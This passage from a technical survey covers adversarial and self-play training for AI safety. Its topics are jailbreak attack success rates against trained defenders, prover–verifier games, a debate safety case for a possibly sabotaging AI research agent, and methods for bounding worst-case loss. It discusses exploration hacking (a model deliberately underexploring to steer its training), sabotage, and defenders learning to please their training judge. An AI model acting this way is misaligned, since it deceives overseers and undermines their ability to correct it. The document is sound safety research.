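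This version also gives a tighter bound in the approximate case. If the defender's average reward on each prompt is within ε of the best possible, and every unsafe response scores at least 1 below the best, the chance of an unsafe response to any prompt is at most ε. With the ordinary equilibrium and safe rewards of up to 1, that chance can be as high as (1 + ε₁ + ε₂)/2.

The proof doesn't involve the attacker. It shows that a defender is safe on every prompt if it responds well to every prompt, but whether it responds well to every prompt is harder to check. Wen and colleagues alternate between training the defender on prompts from a frozen attacker and training the attacker against a frozen defender. The defender earns rewards only on prompts that the attacker sends, so a small ε on those prompts doesn't imply a small ε on the rest.

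### Attacks on the trained defenders

Liu and colleagues tested their defenders on 11 fixed benchmarks and with three attacks that adapt to the defender. Wen and colleagues used a wider range of adaptive attacks and included Self-RedTeam in the comparison. GCG follows gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model comply. PAIR and TAP have a language model rewrite the request repeatedly. AutoDAN evolves a population of prompts, and AutoDAN-Turbo is its successor. X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns of conversation. The table gives success rates against a 7-billion-parameter model before and after each kind of training.

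| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrevised requests | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |
| X-Teaming | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |

(For X-Teaming, the figure is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of ten strategies worked.)

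Both methods made the model harder to attack in every test, but neither brought it near the equilibrium in the theorems, where every attack's success rate would be zero. X-Teaming is arguably outside the game, which consists of one prompt and one response, but the other attacks are inside it. If the judge in these tests was right about which responses were harmful, the theorems imply that training had not reached an equilibrium, because those other attacks succeeded.

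Wen and colleagues write that their game gradually stabilises and reaches an equilibrium. They base this on matches between attackers and defenders saved at different stages of training, in which the attacker had increasing difficulty making progress. But AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded more than half the time against the finished defender, so the training attacker's difficulty did not reliably indicate how well other attackers could do.

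The attackers in both projects had known limits. Wen and colleagues first trained their attacker on examples covering 20 rewriting strategies, because a standard model often refused to write attacks. They report that the attacker's exploration depends heavily on this initial training and on the size of the model. Liu and colleagues sorted their attacks by a published list of 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, where the defender kept changing, no tactic exceeded 30%, but the attacks were still only as varied as an even mixture of 4.6 tactics.

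The theorems also define safety by the judge's verdict. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the original 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers about 25% of the time according to Qwen3Guard, the judge used to train MAGIC. GPT-4o, the judge for the single-turn attacks in the table, put the rate for unrevised HarmBench requests at 25.6%. After training with MAGIC, the rate was 1.9% under Qwen3Guard and 13.4% under GPT-4o. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if the defender had partly learned to get safe ratings from its training judge. Liu and colleagues argue that their own gains are not an artefact of the judge, because the defender also improved under judges not used in its training. That is good evidence of a real improvement, though it could still be smaller than the training judge's ratings suggest.

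### A population-based solver

An earlier paper, *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023), used PSRO itself. It had a population of attackers and a population of defenders, all 3-billion-parameter language models. The attacker and defender each sent three messages. A model trained on human judgements scored the defender's replies for toxicity, and attackers earned a bonus for differing from earlier attackers.

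Ma and colleagues prove that their method converges to an approximate equilibrium in the same sense as fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly responds to the other's average past behaviour. The proof assumes that each new strategy exactly maximises the payoff plus the diversity bonus, and that the weight on the bonus shrinks to zero. The experiments use reinforcement learning in place of exact maximisation, so they do not meet the first assumption.

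In Ma and colleagues' experiments, measured exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. For scale, average toxicity scores in their comparison matches ranged from −9.65 to 10.02. They take the fall as a sign that the method has found the equilibrium. But because the best responses were not exact, the final value of about 0.8 is a lower bound on the true exploitability.

Their own results suggest that the final defender was not playing a best response. At the claimed equilibrium, about 10% of attacks in the later messages still succeeded. If the toxicity model scores refusals as safe, the defender could have gained by refusing everything, because that would have stopped these attacks and the game has no penalty for over-refusal.

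Ma and colleagues tested their models against each other and against models that had trained alone with a fixed opponent. A defender that had trained alone averaged a toxicity of −9.65 against its training opponent, which is very safe. Against an attacker from the population, it averaged 7.43, which is very toxic. The population's defender did much better, averaging −6.90 against an attacker that had trained alone. But that attacker had learned to beat a different defender, so its failure is weak evidence of what an attacker trained against the population would achieve.

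### Prover–verifier games

The verifier in the toy example faced only attackers. In a prover–verifier game, it also has to accept correct answers. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies yes-or-no questions where the prover always argues for "yes" and the verifier tries to answer correctly. The two therefore share a goal when the right answer is "yes", but the prover is an attacker when it is "no".

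Prover–verifier training aims for a verifier that is complete and sound. It is complete if some prover can always convince it when the answer is "yes", and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is "no". Soundness, like the worst-case loss, concerns every possible attack.

Because the two sides sometimes cooperate, the game is not zero-sum, and some equilibria can be much better than others. A verifier that ignores the prover and a prover that sends nothing useful can form a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by changing strategy alone. Anil and colleagues therefore compare eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players see the question.

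If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can just output the right answer, and it learns nothing about checking proofs. If the prover has to commit first, its best option is to send messages that reveal nothing. In the versions that work, the verifier commits to a strategy before anyone sees the question, and the prover then chooses its best reply. An equilibrium of such a game is called a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. Anil and colleagues prove that the players have reached one exactly when the verifier is complete and sound, provided that such a verifier is available. A verifier that fell short could do better by switching to a complete and sound one, because the prover would respond with correct proofs.

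The definition assumes an exact oracle, meaning that the prover always finds its best reply. Anil and colleagues don't train for this equilibrium directly, because working out how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier takes a lot of computation. They search for an ordinary Nash equilibrium and then check whether it also meets the stronger definition.

They test the verifier against fresh attackers by freezing it and then either continuing to train the prover or optimising individual messages directly to make the verifier output "yes". They don't rely on the verifier's accuracy during training because the prover may have a "tell", an irrelevant feature that appears only when it is arguing for a wrong answer. The verifier can then score well by detecting the tell without checking the proof.

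The test used two small tasks. In the first, the prover sends one of 16 symbols to tell the verifier about a single bit. In the second, the verifier has to find the colour of a small plus sign in a 10-by-10 image but can look at only part of it, so the prover suggests where to look. When the prover continued training against the frozen verifier, precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) was 1.0 in both tasks. When messages were optimised directly, it was 1.0 in the first task and 0.99 in the second. Verifiers that had trained only with cooperative provers had a precision of zero.

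The contrast shows that training against a dishonest prover matters. But Anil and colleagues note that the verifier might still accept wrong proofs that are difficult to find. They also warn that using a verifier before training has reached an equilibrium could lead to unexpected behaviour. In the first task, anyone can check whether the verifier accepts a wrong proof by trying all 16 symbols, which amounts to an exact best response, but a verifier that reads text can't be checked this way.

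### Dishonest solutions to mathematics problems

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models solving grade-school mathematics problems. The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier was smaller. In each round, the verifier learned to predict whether solutions were correct, using an even mixture of solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trained in two roles: a helpful prover, which was rewarded more for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky prover, which was rewarded more for incorrect solutions that convinced it.

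Their Theorem 1 resembles the result by Anil and colleagues. A verifier-leading equilibrium exists if and only if the completeness and soundness conditions hold. "Soundness" then means three different things as the paper moves from the theorem to the experiments:

- In the theorem, the verifier must reject wrong solutions from every possible deterministic prover.
- In the general definition, it must reject wrong solutions from provers in the same model family as the helpful one.
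- In the experiments, it must have a low rate of false acceptances against attacks produced with limited optimisation.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge these differences. They choose the second definition because they want to know whether one can trust solutions from models of a given size, design and training method. They say they have no formal guarantee that neural networks will find the equilibrium efficiently, but that in practice training can find an approximate local equilibrium. On the third difference, they write that more comprehensive attacks bring them closer to measuring soundness.

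The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds, including with attacks that differed from those in training, while the sneaky prover's errors became subtler. As training continued, people checking solutions under time pressure became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions and more accurate on the helpful prover's. Training of this kind therefore strengthens the attacker as well as the defender, and a person who replaces the verifier at the end faces the stronger attacker.

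A sneaky prover can fail for at least three reasons. The verifier may be sound, it may be reacting to a tell in the prover's output, or the prover may not have found the wrong solutions that would convince the verifier. Optimising the prover further against a frozen verifier can expose a tell, because the prover can learn to avoid it. Unless the prover's search comes with a guarantee, though, it may still have missed wrong solutions that would succeed.

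Kirchner and colleagues have an advantage over the red-teaming projects here because they know the right answer to every problem. A program can therefore decide whether a solution's final answer is wrong, and the attacker can't score points by exploiting a judge's mistakes about harm. The main unknown is then how far the sneaky prover falls short of a best response. Researchers designed debate for questions that nobody can grade, where the payoff is uncertain as well.

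### The debate safety case

In debate, two AI systems argue about a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that honest arguments win more often, so that a judge who knows less than the debaters can still reward correct answers.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, ask what a company would have to show to rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Theirs concerns a hypothetical, slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. It has four main claims:

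1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with that error rate.

The first two claims correspond to the two premises of the red-teaming argument, but Buhl and colleagues say the company must prove that an equilibrium has been reached. They also need less from the equilibrium, since their conclusion allows some mistakes. It can allow them because the agent works in an isolated data centre that operators reset regularly, and a small number of errors should not be able to do serious damage.

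They divide the first claim into three subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence they offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An efficient pair of debaters at an approximate global equilibrium exists | A mathematical proof for the chosen form of debate | A proof for debaters with realistic computing power |
| Training has converged to a local equilibrium | Diminishing returns from training, and outputs that look roughly reasonable | Little, since the subclaim is modest |
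| The local equilibrium is approximately global | A result on efficient computation in much simpler games, and exploration guarantees | A link to real training methods, and a way to get the guarantees |

#### An efficient equilibrium exists

Earlier theory shows that debaters with unlimited computing power could help an efficient judge settle a very large class of questions. Real debaters have limited computing power, so the sketch by Buhl and colleagues needs a stronger result. They have in mind prover–estimator debate, in which one debater, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims and the other, Bob, assigns a probability to each. They require that Bob need only a polynomial factor more computation than Alice.

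This requirement addresses obfuscated arguments, a known weakness of debate. In such an argument, the conclusion is false and some step is wrong, but neither debater can find the wrong step in feasible time. An honest debater with unlimited computation would point to it and win. In this report's terms, the best reply exists in the full game but no efficient oracle finds it, so a dishonest strategy can survive at an equilibrium between efficient players. Buhl and colleagues believe that prover–estimator debate makes obfuscated arguments a losing strategy, but only for questions where small changes in the probabilities don't change the outcome. They leave the evidence for this stability condition blank.

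#### Training has converged locally

The second subclaim is only that neither debater can improve through small changes to its model's weights. A flat reward curve is reasonable evidence for this, and the sketch requires little more. But a flat curve can't support the third subclaim, as the stalled attackers in Go showed.

#### The local equilibrium is approximately global

The third subclaim says, in effect, that both debaters' shortfalls are small. Buhl and colleagues break it down again.

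Debate training must be able to find the global equilibrium in a reasonable time. The paper calls its evidence for this weak. Algorithms can compute equilibria efficiently for games in which one player leads and all the strategies fit in a table, but a debate between language models is not such a game. The paper also raises the concern that some knowledge comes from experience with many examples, and that turning it into step-by-step arguments could require enormous debates.

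Second, if training ends somewhere else, the main cause should be exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying strategies so that training won't reinforce them. They describe this as "mostly a hunch" and again leave the evidence blank. Training could instead get stuck at a local optimum, and they say they have no good evidence against this. The model could also manipulate its own training by exploiting knowledge of how its weights will change, but they assume that a slightly superhuman system couldn't do this.

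Third, the company must rule out exploration hacking. This requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models are not giving up high rewards from strategies they haven't explored. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get robust guarantees of this kind, and call this a "major gap" in the sketch.

### Routes to an exploration guarantee

One of the early ideas they list is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob. If Alice's reward barely falls, this is some evidence that training had not left a large weakness in her play. The test is the same as running a new attacker against a finished defender, except that Alice and Bob are both roles of the system under test, so a model that holds back as Alice could also hold back as Bob.

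A company can estimate how much reward a stronger model should be able to find by drawing many answers from a weaker model it trusts and taking the best score. If the stronger model earns less than that, it has missed something. If it earns more, the comparison gives no reason to suspect a failure, but it can't rule out strategies that the trusted model couldn't find.

Other proposals aim to provide evidence that a failed search cannot. Researchers could train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. They could study the structure of the weights to find extra training data that would have an unusually large effect on the reward, or use a formal explanation of the model's behaviour to estimate whether it stopped improving because it had reached the equilibrium. They could also train models to hold back, then test which methods make them explore. Buhl and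 colleagues strongly expect that success will require new techniques for examining the model's internals.

They are optimistic mainly because the problem is well defined, and they think methods such as these are more likely to work when the objective is clear. An exploration guarantee concerns a measurable quantity, the reward a model could earn but hasn't, whereas researchers trying to show that a model isn't scheming first have to decide what counts as scheming. However, the guarantee is only as useful as the reward, because a model that explores thoroughly under a bad judge gets better at misleading that judge. The second main claim therefore has to hold too. They also expect a company to combine the debate argument with independent evidence, such as tests of the system's behaviour, so that the whole case can survive a flaw in one part.

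The Go experiments suggest that deliberate under-exploration may not be the main obstacle, although a clear objective makes the problem easier to state. Those attackers had no reason to hold back, and several still got stuck. A method that only detected exploration hacking would not have detected these failures. An exploration guarantee, as Buhl and colleagues broadly define it, would cover them because it limits how much reward a model has missed, whatever the reason.

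## Upper bounds and other evidence that no strong attack remains

Nobody yet knows how to get an exploration guarantee for a language model, but operators have three other options. They can search for attacks more effectively, measure how often their search finds exploits they know exist, or prove an upper bound on the defender's worst-case loss, which is the only option that rules out attacks nobody has thought of.

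### An exact check before accepting the stop

The proof that the algorithm has found an equilibrium when it halts relies only on the final pair of oracle calls. An operator can therefore use a fast, unreliable search during the run and save a slow, exact one for the end.

This works in a game about police checkpoints, which Mumbai introduced after the 2008 attacks. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) studies a version in which the defender places a fixed number of checkpoints on roads. The attacker picks a route from the coast to a target and earns the target's value if the route avoids every checkpoint. With only 20 intersections and a road between every pair, there are about 2 billion ways to place five checkpoints and 6.6 × 10^18 routes. Finding a best response is NP-hard for both sides, so no known algorithm does it quickly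 in every case. The paper's program, RUGGED, finds exact best responses by integer programming (optimisation over yes-or-no choices) and could handle a simplified map of southern Mumbai with about 250 intersections.

*Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks* (Jain, Conitzer and Tambe, 2013) extended this to the whole city, with 9,503 intersections and 20,416 streets. Their program, SNARES, owes part of its speed to better starting strategies. It also tries a quick heuristic before running an exact oracle. For the defender, the heuristic adds checkpoints one at a time, always on the road that carries the most valuable attack traffic not yet intercepted. If the result improves on the current mixture by more than 0.001, it joins the restricted game. Otherwise the exact oracle runs. The attacker's side works the same way. The loop stops only when both exact oracles find no improvement of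 more than 0.001, so a poor heuristic can add rounds but can't make the loop stop too early.

Exact double oracle also exists for games with several moves. The algorithm in *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2014) restricts each player to selected sequences of actions instead of complete strategies, and finds new sequences with fast best-response algorithms.

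Someone who only wants to deploy the defender can skip the exact search for defender strategies, because the worst-case loss depends only on the attacker's shortfall. An exact search for attacks is useful even if it is interrupted, because an integer-programming solver tracks both the best attack it has found and an upper bound on the value of any attack. If it runs out of time with an attack worth 0.12 and an upper bound of 0.15, the attacker's shortfall is at most 0.03. A reinforcement learner that stopped with the same attack would not provide an upper bound.

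### Giving the attacker extra powers

The solver gets its ceiling from a relaxation, an easier problem in which the attacker can do everything it can do in the real one and more. The best attack in the easier problem earns at least as much as the best real attack, so

u(â, τ) ≤ worst-case loss ≤ best payoff of an attacker with extra powers

Suppose a verifier checks every answer with a learned model. After submission, it also picks 70% of answers at random and recomputes them in full, a check that never passes a wrong answer. A learned attacker fools the model one time in 15, so it gets past the whole verifier 2% of the time. Finding the best attack on the model is infeasible, but the operator can assume the attacker fools the model every time. Even that attacker succeeds only when its answer isn't recomputed, which happens 30% of the time.

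The worst-case loss lies between 2% and 30%, and the evidence does not favour the midpoint or either bound. This interval is narrow enough for a buyer who can tolerate a loss of 40%, but not for one who needs it below 5%. Better attacks can raise the lower bound, and recomputing more answers lowers the upper bound. If the system recomputes 90% of answers, the same learned attack succeeds 0.7% of the time and the upper bound falls to 10%.

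Intervals also change how verifiers compare. A second verifier with an interval of 5% to 12% has a higher measured loss than the first, but a much lower upper bound.

The extra powers must go to the attacker. RANGER, an earlier program for the checkpoint game, simplified the problem by adding up the probabilities of the checkpoints along a route. The sum double-counts the cases in which two checkpoints cover the same route, so it overstates the chance of catching the attacker. In an example from Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, three parallel roads lead to a target worth 1, one road continues from there to a target worth H, and the defender has two checkpoints. For H = 100, their formulas put RANGER's prediction of the attacker's earnings at about 0.5. The formulas also show that an attacker who picks one of the three roads at random and continues to the second target earns at least 16.9 against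 RANGER's defense. If the defender had always guarded the last road, and one of the other three at random, no attacker could have earned more than 2/3.

Another way to strengthen the attacker is to tell it which pure strategy the defender drew. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, use this to bound what a player could gain by switching. For the defender's worst-case loss, the bound is

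max over a of u(a, τ) ≤ sum over d of τ(d) × [max over a of u(a, d)]

Computing the right-hand side requires one exact best response to each pure strategy, and the operator can reuse these responses for every mixture. The bound ignores the protection from randomising. When the toy verifier picks evenly among its three checks, an attacker that knows which check it will face always succeeds, so the bound is 100% although the true figure is 67%.

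Even a loose bound can help in choosing a mixture. Wang and colleagues took 30 small restricted games from a random game with 200 strategies per player. In each one, they found the mixture that minimised the larger of the two players' bounds. This mixture was less exploitable than the restricted equilibrium in 22 games, equally exploitable in two and more exploitable in six.

#### Neural networks

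In work on certified robustness, researchers use relaxations to try to prove that no alteration up to a given size changes an image classifier's output. A simple method tracks, layer by layer, the range of values each unit in the network could take.

Suppose an alteration can move x anywhere between 0 and 1. One unit computes x, another computes x/2, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always x/2, so it never exceeds 0.5. But the method bounds each unit separately, ignoring that both depend on the same x. It subtracts the lowest value of the second unit from the highest value of the first and gets an upper bound of 1. Each further layer can loosen the bound in the same way.

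Upper bounds are much harder to compute for language models because an attacker who writes text can replace the whole input, so there is no small neighbourhood of alterations to cover. Even an attacker who only adds 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^100 possibilities. The bound also gets looser over dozens of layers, and again over every token of a long response. If it reaches 100%, it no longer rules out any attack.

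A proof also needs a mathematical definition of a successful attack. For harmful text, the available definition is usually another model's classification. Even a tight bound would then limit only how often that model classifies text as harmful.

The recomputation example avoids these difficulties because its guarantee comes from a simple component that the operator understands, so it holds no matter how opaque the learned model is. But the operator must recompute most answers, and the method works only for answers that a program can recompute.

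### Anytime double oracle

Better algorithms for the loop can leave the operator with a better defender when training stops early. Ordinary double oracle chooses each side's mixture against the opponent's known strategies. Anytime double oracle, a variant by McAleer and colleagues, chooses it against every strategy the opponent could use in the full game. As a result, its exploitability is 4/3 in the three-strategy game where double oracle's is 4.

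The proof that its exploitability never rises is short. Let D_t be the set of verifiers found by round t, and let W_t be the lowest worst-case loss that any mixture of them can achieve:

W_t = min over mixtures τ of D_t of [max over a of u(a, τ)]

The next set, D_(t+1), contains all of D_t, so the defender can keep its old mixture, and so W_(t+1) is at most W_t. By the same argument, the payoff that the attacker can guarantee never falls. Exploitability is W_t minus that guaranteed payoff, so it cannot rise.

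McAleer and colleagues show that if each side finds its mixture only to within ε, exploitability rises by at most 2ε from one round to the next. These errors don't add up, because exploitability is always within 2ε of a quantity that never rises. It is therefore never more than 2ε above its level in any earlier round.

The learned version, anytime PSRO, loses the guarantee. The proof compares two minima of the same function, the true worst-case loss, which a learned attacker cannot compute. Anytime PSRO trains one attacker while the defender adjusts its weights in response every few training updates, so the defender minimises its loss to that attacker. The next round trains a new attacker, which changes the function being minimised, so the new minimum can be higher even though it is taken over a larger set.

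The true loss can even rise without any change in the set of verifiers. Suppose the toy verifier has all three checks, but the attacker never learns to plant false assumptions. The defender then shifts weight away from the assumption check, and the defender's measured loss falls from 67% to 50% while its true loss rises from 67% to 100%.

*Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) proposes another variant, Self-Play PSRO, which adds a randomised strategy as well as a best response in each round. This helps in games such as a large version of rock-paper-scissors, where an algorithm that adds only pure strategies has to add them all. In tests on Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and other games, Self-Play PSRO often reached low exploitability in far fewer rounds, with no extra game experience per round. Neither method gives an upper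 bound on the exploitability that the attacker has missed.

### Choosing more useful strategies

Many PSRO variants reward new strategies for differing from the old ones, in the hope of finding replies the search would otherwise miss. Most compare strategies by their payoffs against the opponents found so far. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that more diversity of this kind is neither sufficient nor necessary for lower population exploitability, which is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the available strategies can achieve.

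The toy verifier shows why payoffs against known attacks can fail to identify a useful new check. Suppose the known attacks are arithmetic and citation errors, and the defender already has a check for each. The defender can add either a verifier that checks assumptions or one that accepts every answer. Both let through all the known attacks, so a measure based on those payoffs gives them the same score. But adding the assumption check cuts the best achievable worst-case loss from 100% to 67%, while adding the verifier that accepts everything leaves it at 100%.

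Yao and colleagues instead reward a strategy for behaving differently, move by move, from every mixture of the existing ones. They prove that enlarging the set of available mixtures in this way never raises population exploitability. This guarantee is weak, since adding any strategy never raises it either.

#### Which mixture to score

Comparisons between PSRO variants depend on which mixture the researchers score. Wang and colleagues give an example with three strategies, in which strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by 0.1, strategy 3 beats strategy 1 by 3, and strategy 2 beats strategy 3 by 2. Starting from strategy 1, PSRO adds strategy 3 whether its rule is the restricted equilibrium or an even mixture, so both versions hold the same two strategies. The restricted equilibrium plays only strategy 3 and has an exploitability of 4, while the even mixture has an exploitability of 3. Scoring each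 version by its own rule would wrongly suggest that the even-mixture version had explored better. Both versions have a population exploitability of 2.45, which is the exploitability of the best mixture of their two strategies, with about 41% on strategy 1.

#### Global PSRO

Global PSRO (Zhang et al., 2026) chooses new strategies by estimating population exploitability directly. In each round it picks several mixtures of the current strategies, one by a standard rule and the others at random, and trains a reply to each. For each reply, it then trains an attacker to estimate what population exploitability would be if that reply joined the set. It keeps the reply with the lowest estimate, along with that reply's attacker. To reduce computation, it uses one network for all the replies and another for all the attackers.

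In 13-card Goofspiel, the largest game tested, its final population exploitability was 0.046 after 154 million steps of play, on a scale that divides by the number of players. The best competing method scored 0.132, and ordinary PSRO scored 0.193. The method of Yao and colleagues scored between 0.149 and 0.309 depending on the mixing rule, and with the equilibrium rule it did no better than ordinary PSRO.

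The Goofspiel figures are estimates from learned attackers, because the exact calculation takes a lot of computation. They can be too low if the attacker is weak, or too high if the mixture is still some way from the best one. The results show signs of such errors, because some estimates rise during training, while true population exploitability cannot rise as a run adds strategies. The average estimate for Global PSRO rose from 0.056 to 0.084 between 77 and 96 million steps, and the average for PSRO with an even mixture rose from 0.200 to 0.254 later in training. Global PSRO's lead over the next-best method is larger than either rise, so the ranking is probably right. The 0.046 is still not an upper bound, and the method's convergence theorems assume an exact oracle.

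#### Replies written as code

In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), Hennes, Li and colleagues replace the reinforcement learner with a language model that writes each reply as a program. The model receives the rules of the game and the opponents' code, or a summary of it. In the strongest versions, it then revises its program based on test scores.

They tested the method on matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs, mostly from past competitions. They define exploitability as the loss to whichever of the 43 is most successful. The best version lost 25 points per match, and PSRO with a reinforcement learner lost 423. These scores are lower bounds and could be far below the true exploitability. For example, a deterministic program would lose all 1,000 throws to an opponent that ran a copy of it to predict each move, but none of the 43 has a copy.

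The poker test used only three opponents, one that always calls, one that always folds and one that plays a near-perfect equilibrium strategy. The programs lost the most to the equilibrium strategy, although the Leduc results showed that such strategies make poor test attackers.

A language model may be more valuable as an additional attacker than as a replacement for the reinforcement learner. It can propose plausible strategies from the start, so it doesn't depend on finding a first success by chance, as a reinforcement learner does. If it beats a defender that the reinforcement learner couldn't, the lower bound on that defender's exploitability rises.

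### How much a failed search should change your mind

None of these searches bounds the shortfall, but a failure still counts as evidence. How much depends on the search's detection rate, the probability s that it finds an exploit if there is one. "Exploit" needs a threshold here, such as an attack that succeeds more than 5% of the time. If p is the probability of an exploit before the search, Bayes' rule gives the probability after it finds nothing:

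p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + 1 − p]

This assumes that the operator checks every reported exploit, so the search produces no false alarms. Because so many published defences have failed, 90% is a reasonable starting point for a new defence that relies on a language model.

| Detection rate of the failed search | Chance of an exploit, starting from 90% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 33% |
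| 95% | 31% | 5% |
| 99% | 8% | 1% |

Suppose someone is 90% confident that an exploit exists. If a search that detects half of all exploits finds none, their confidence should fall only to 82%. A second failed search with the same detection rate lowers it to 69% if the two searches miss exploits independently, but leaves it at 82% if both miss the same ones.

#### Planted exploits

Operators can estimate the detection rate by planting exploits and measuring the share that the test attackers find. Someone outside the test team alters copies of the defender so that each accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, for example any proof that cites a certain invented lemma. The test attackers then search each copy with their usual methods and budget, without knowing what to look for.

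Testing attackers on only a few planted exploits gives an imprecise estimate of how often they find one. If they find 19 of 20, the estimate is 95%, but the true rate could be as low as 78% at the 95% confidence level. With a 78% rate, a failed search lowers a 90% prior probability that a strong exploit remains to 66%, whereas a 95% rate would lower it to 31%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95%, the attackers would have to find 59 out of 59.

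A more serious problem is that planted exploits may be easier to find than the ones that remain in a finished defender, which are those the training attackers missed. Suppose half of all exploits are easy, with a 95% chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. A search would then find 50% of a fresh batch of planted exploits. Suppose also that the training attackers had the same detection rates and the defender fixed everything they found. Of the exploits that survive, 95% are hard, and a further search by the same methods finds only 9.5% of them all. An operator who used the 50% figure would greatly overestimate how strongly a failed search indicates that no exploits remain.

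Planting the exploits before training reduces this bias. The operator runs the loop, then measures how often the final search detects the exploits that survived. But the operator still chooses what to plant, and people tend to plant the kinds of mistake they can imagine, which are also the kinds they design attackers to find. Planting an exploit may also leave traces that make it easier to spot than a natural weakness. The measured detection rate can also be too low. If the operator plants the signature-based backdoor described earlier, the rate will be close to zero, though ordinary training might never produce such a weakness.

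Testing an attack method on known exploits avoids some of these problems. For example, researchers could run a method intended for Go programs from scratch against a KataGo network from before the patches. If it doesn't find the cyclic attack, its failure against a newer network is weak evidence that no strong attack remains. The test is fair only if nobody tuned the method with the cyclic attack in mind.

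#### The 3/n rule

Suppose an attacker makes n independent attempts with a fixed method and all of them fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that all n fail is (1 − q)^n. This equals 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The method's success rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is about 0.03% after 10,000 failures.

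The rule applies only to the attacker that made the attempts. If all 10,000 answers contained arithmetic errors, the result is no evidence about an attacker that plants false assumptions. The rule also gives less assurance against an attacker that can keep trying. If q is 3/n, an attacker with n more attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, and if the successful answer works again, every later attempt can succeed.

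Attempts within one reinforcement-learning run are not independent, because the policy changes in response to earlier results. The operator can instead apply the rule to attempts by a frozen policy or to whole training runs. If ten runs with different random seeds all fail to find an exploit, the chance that another run of the same kind would find one is below 26%, with 95% confidence. The 3/n approximation gives 30% because it is less accurate for small n. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 failed runs, and few projects could run that many.

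### Attacks from other runs and other methods

Reusing existing attacks is the way to widen a test that takes the least compute. Researchers who have trained several defenders can pool the attackers from all those runs and measure how much each defender loses to the best of them. This requires simulated games but no new training.

The pooled score is only a lower bound on true exploitability, and Wang and colleagues found that it can rank methods in the wrong order. In a simplified poker game where they could also compute exact values, some mixtures with high true exploitability had low exploitability within the pool. PSRO with an even mixing rule did better than its rivals on the pooled score but worse on the exact one. A defender can look safe because the other runs in the pool happened to produce few attacks that work against it.

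Pooling attacks across runs is most useful for rejecting defenders. If an attack from another run succeeds 40% of the time, the defender fails any requirement that its loss stay below 5%. Even if every pooled attack stays below 5%, an attack that no run found could still do better.

A more demanding test is a held-out attacker, which uses a method that was not used to train the defender or to choose between versions of it. Once the operator patches the defender in response to the result, that method is no longer held out, and testing the patched version requires a new held-out method.

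An operator with several attack methods can also estimate how much a new method tends to add. Suppose it has a gradient-based search, a reinforcement-learned attacker, an evolutionary search and a team of people. It trains a defender against three of these, tests it with the fourth, and repeats this with a different method left out each time. If the left-out methods beat the best attacks from the other three by 3, 20, 8 and 35 percentage points, the operator has reason to expect that a fifth method could add 10 or 20 points, and perhaps more, to the loss it had planned to report as the worst case.

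The estimate is rough because it rests on four methods, all of which the operator already knew about, and because a defender trained against all four might hold up better than any of the four defenders tested. It also requires four complete training runs.
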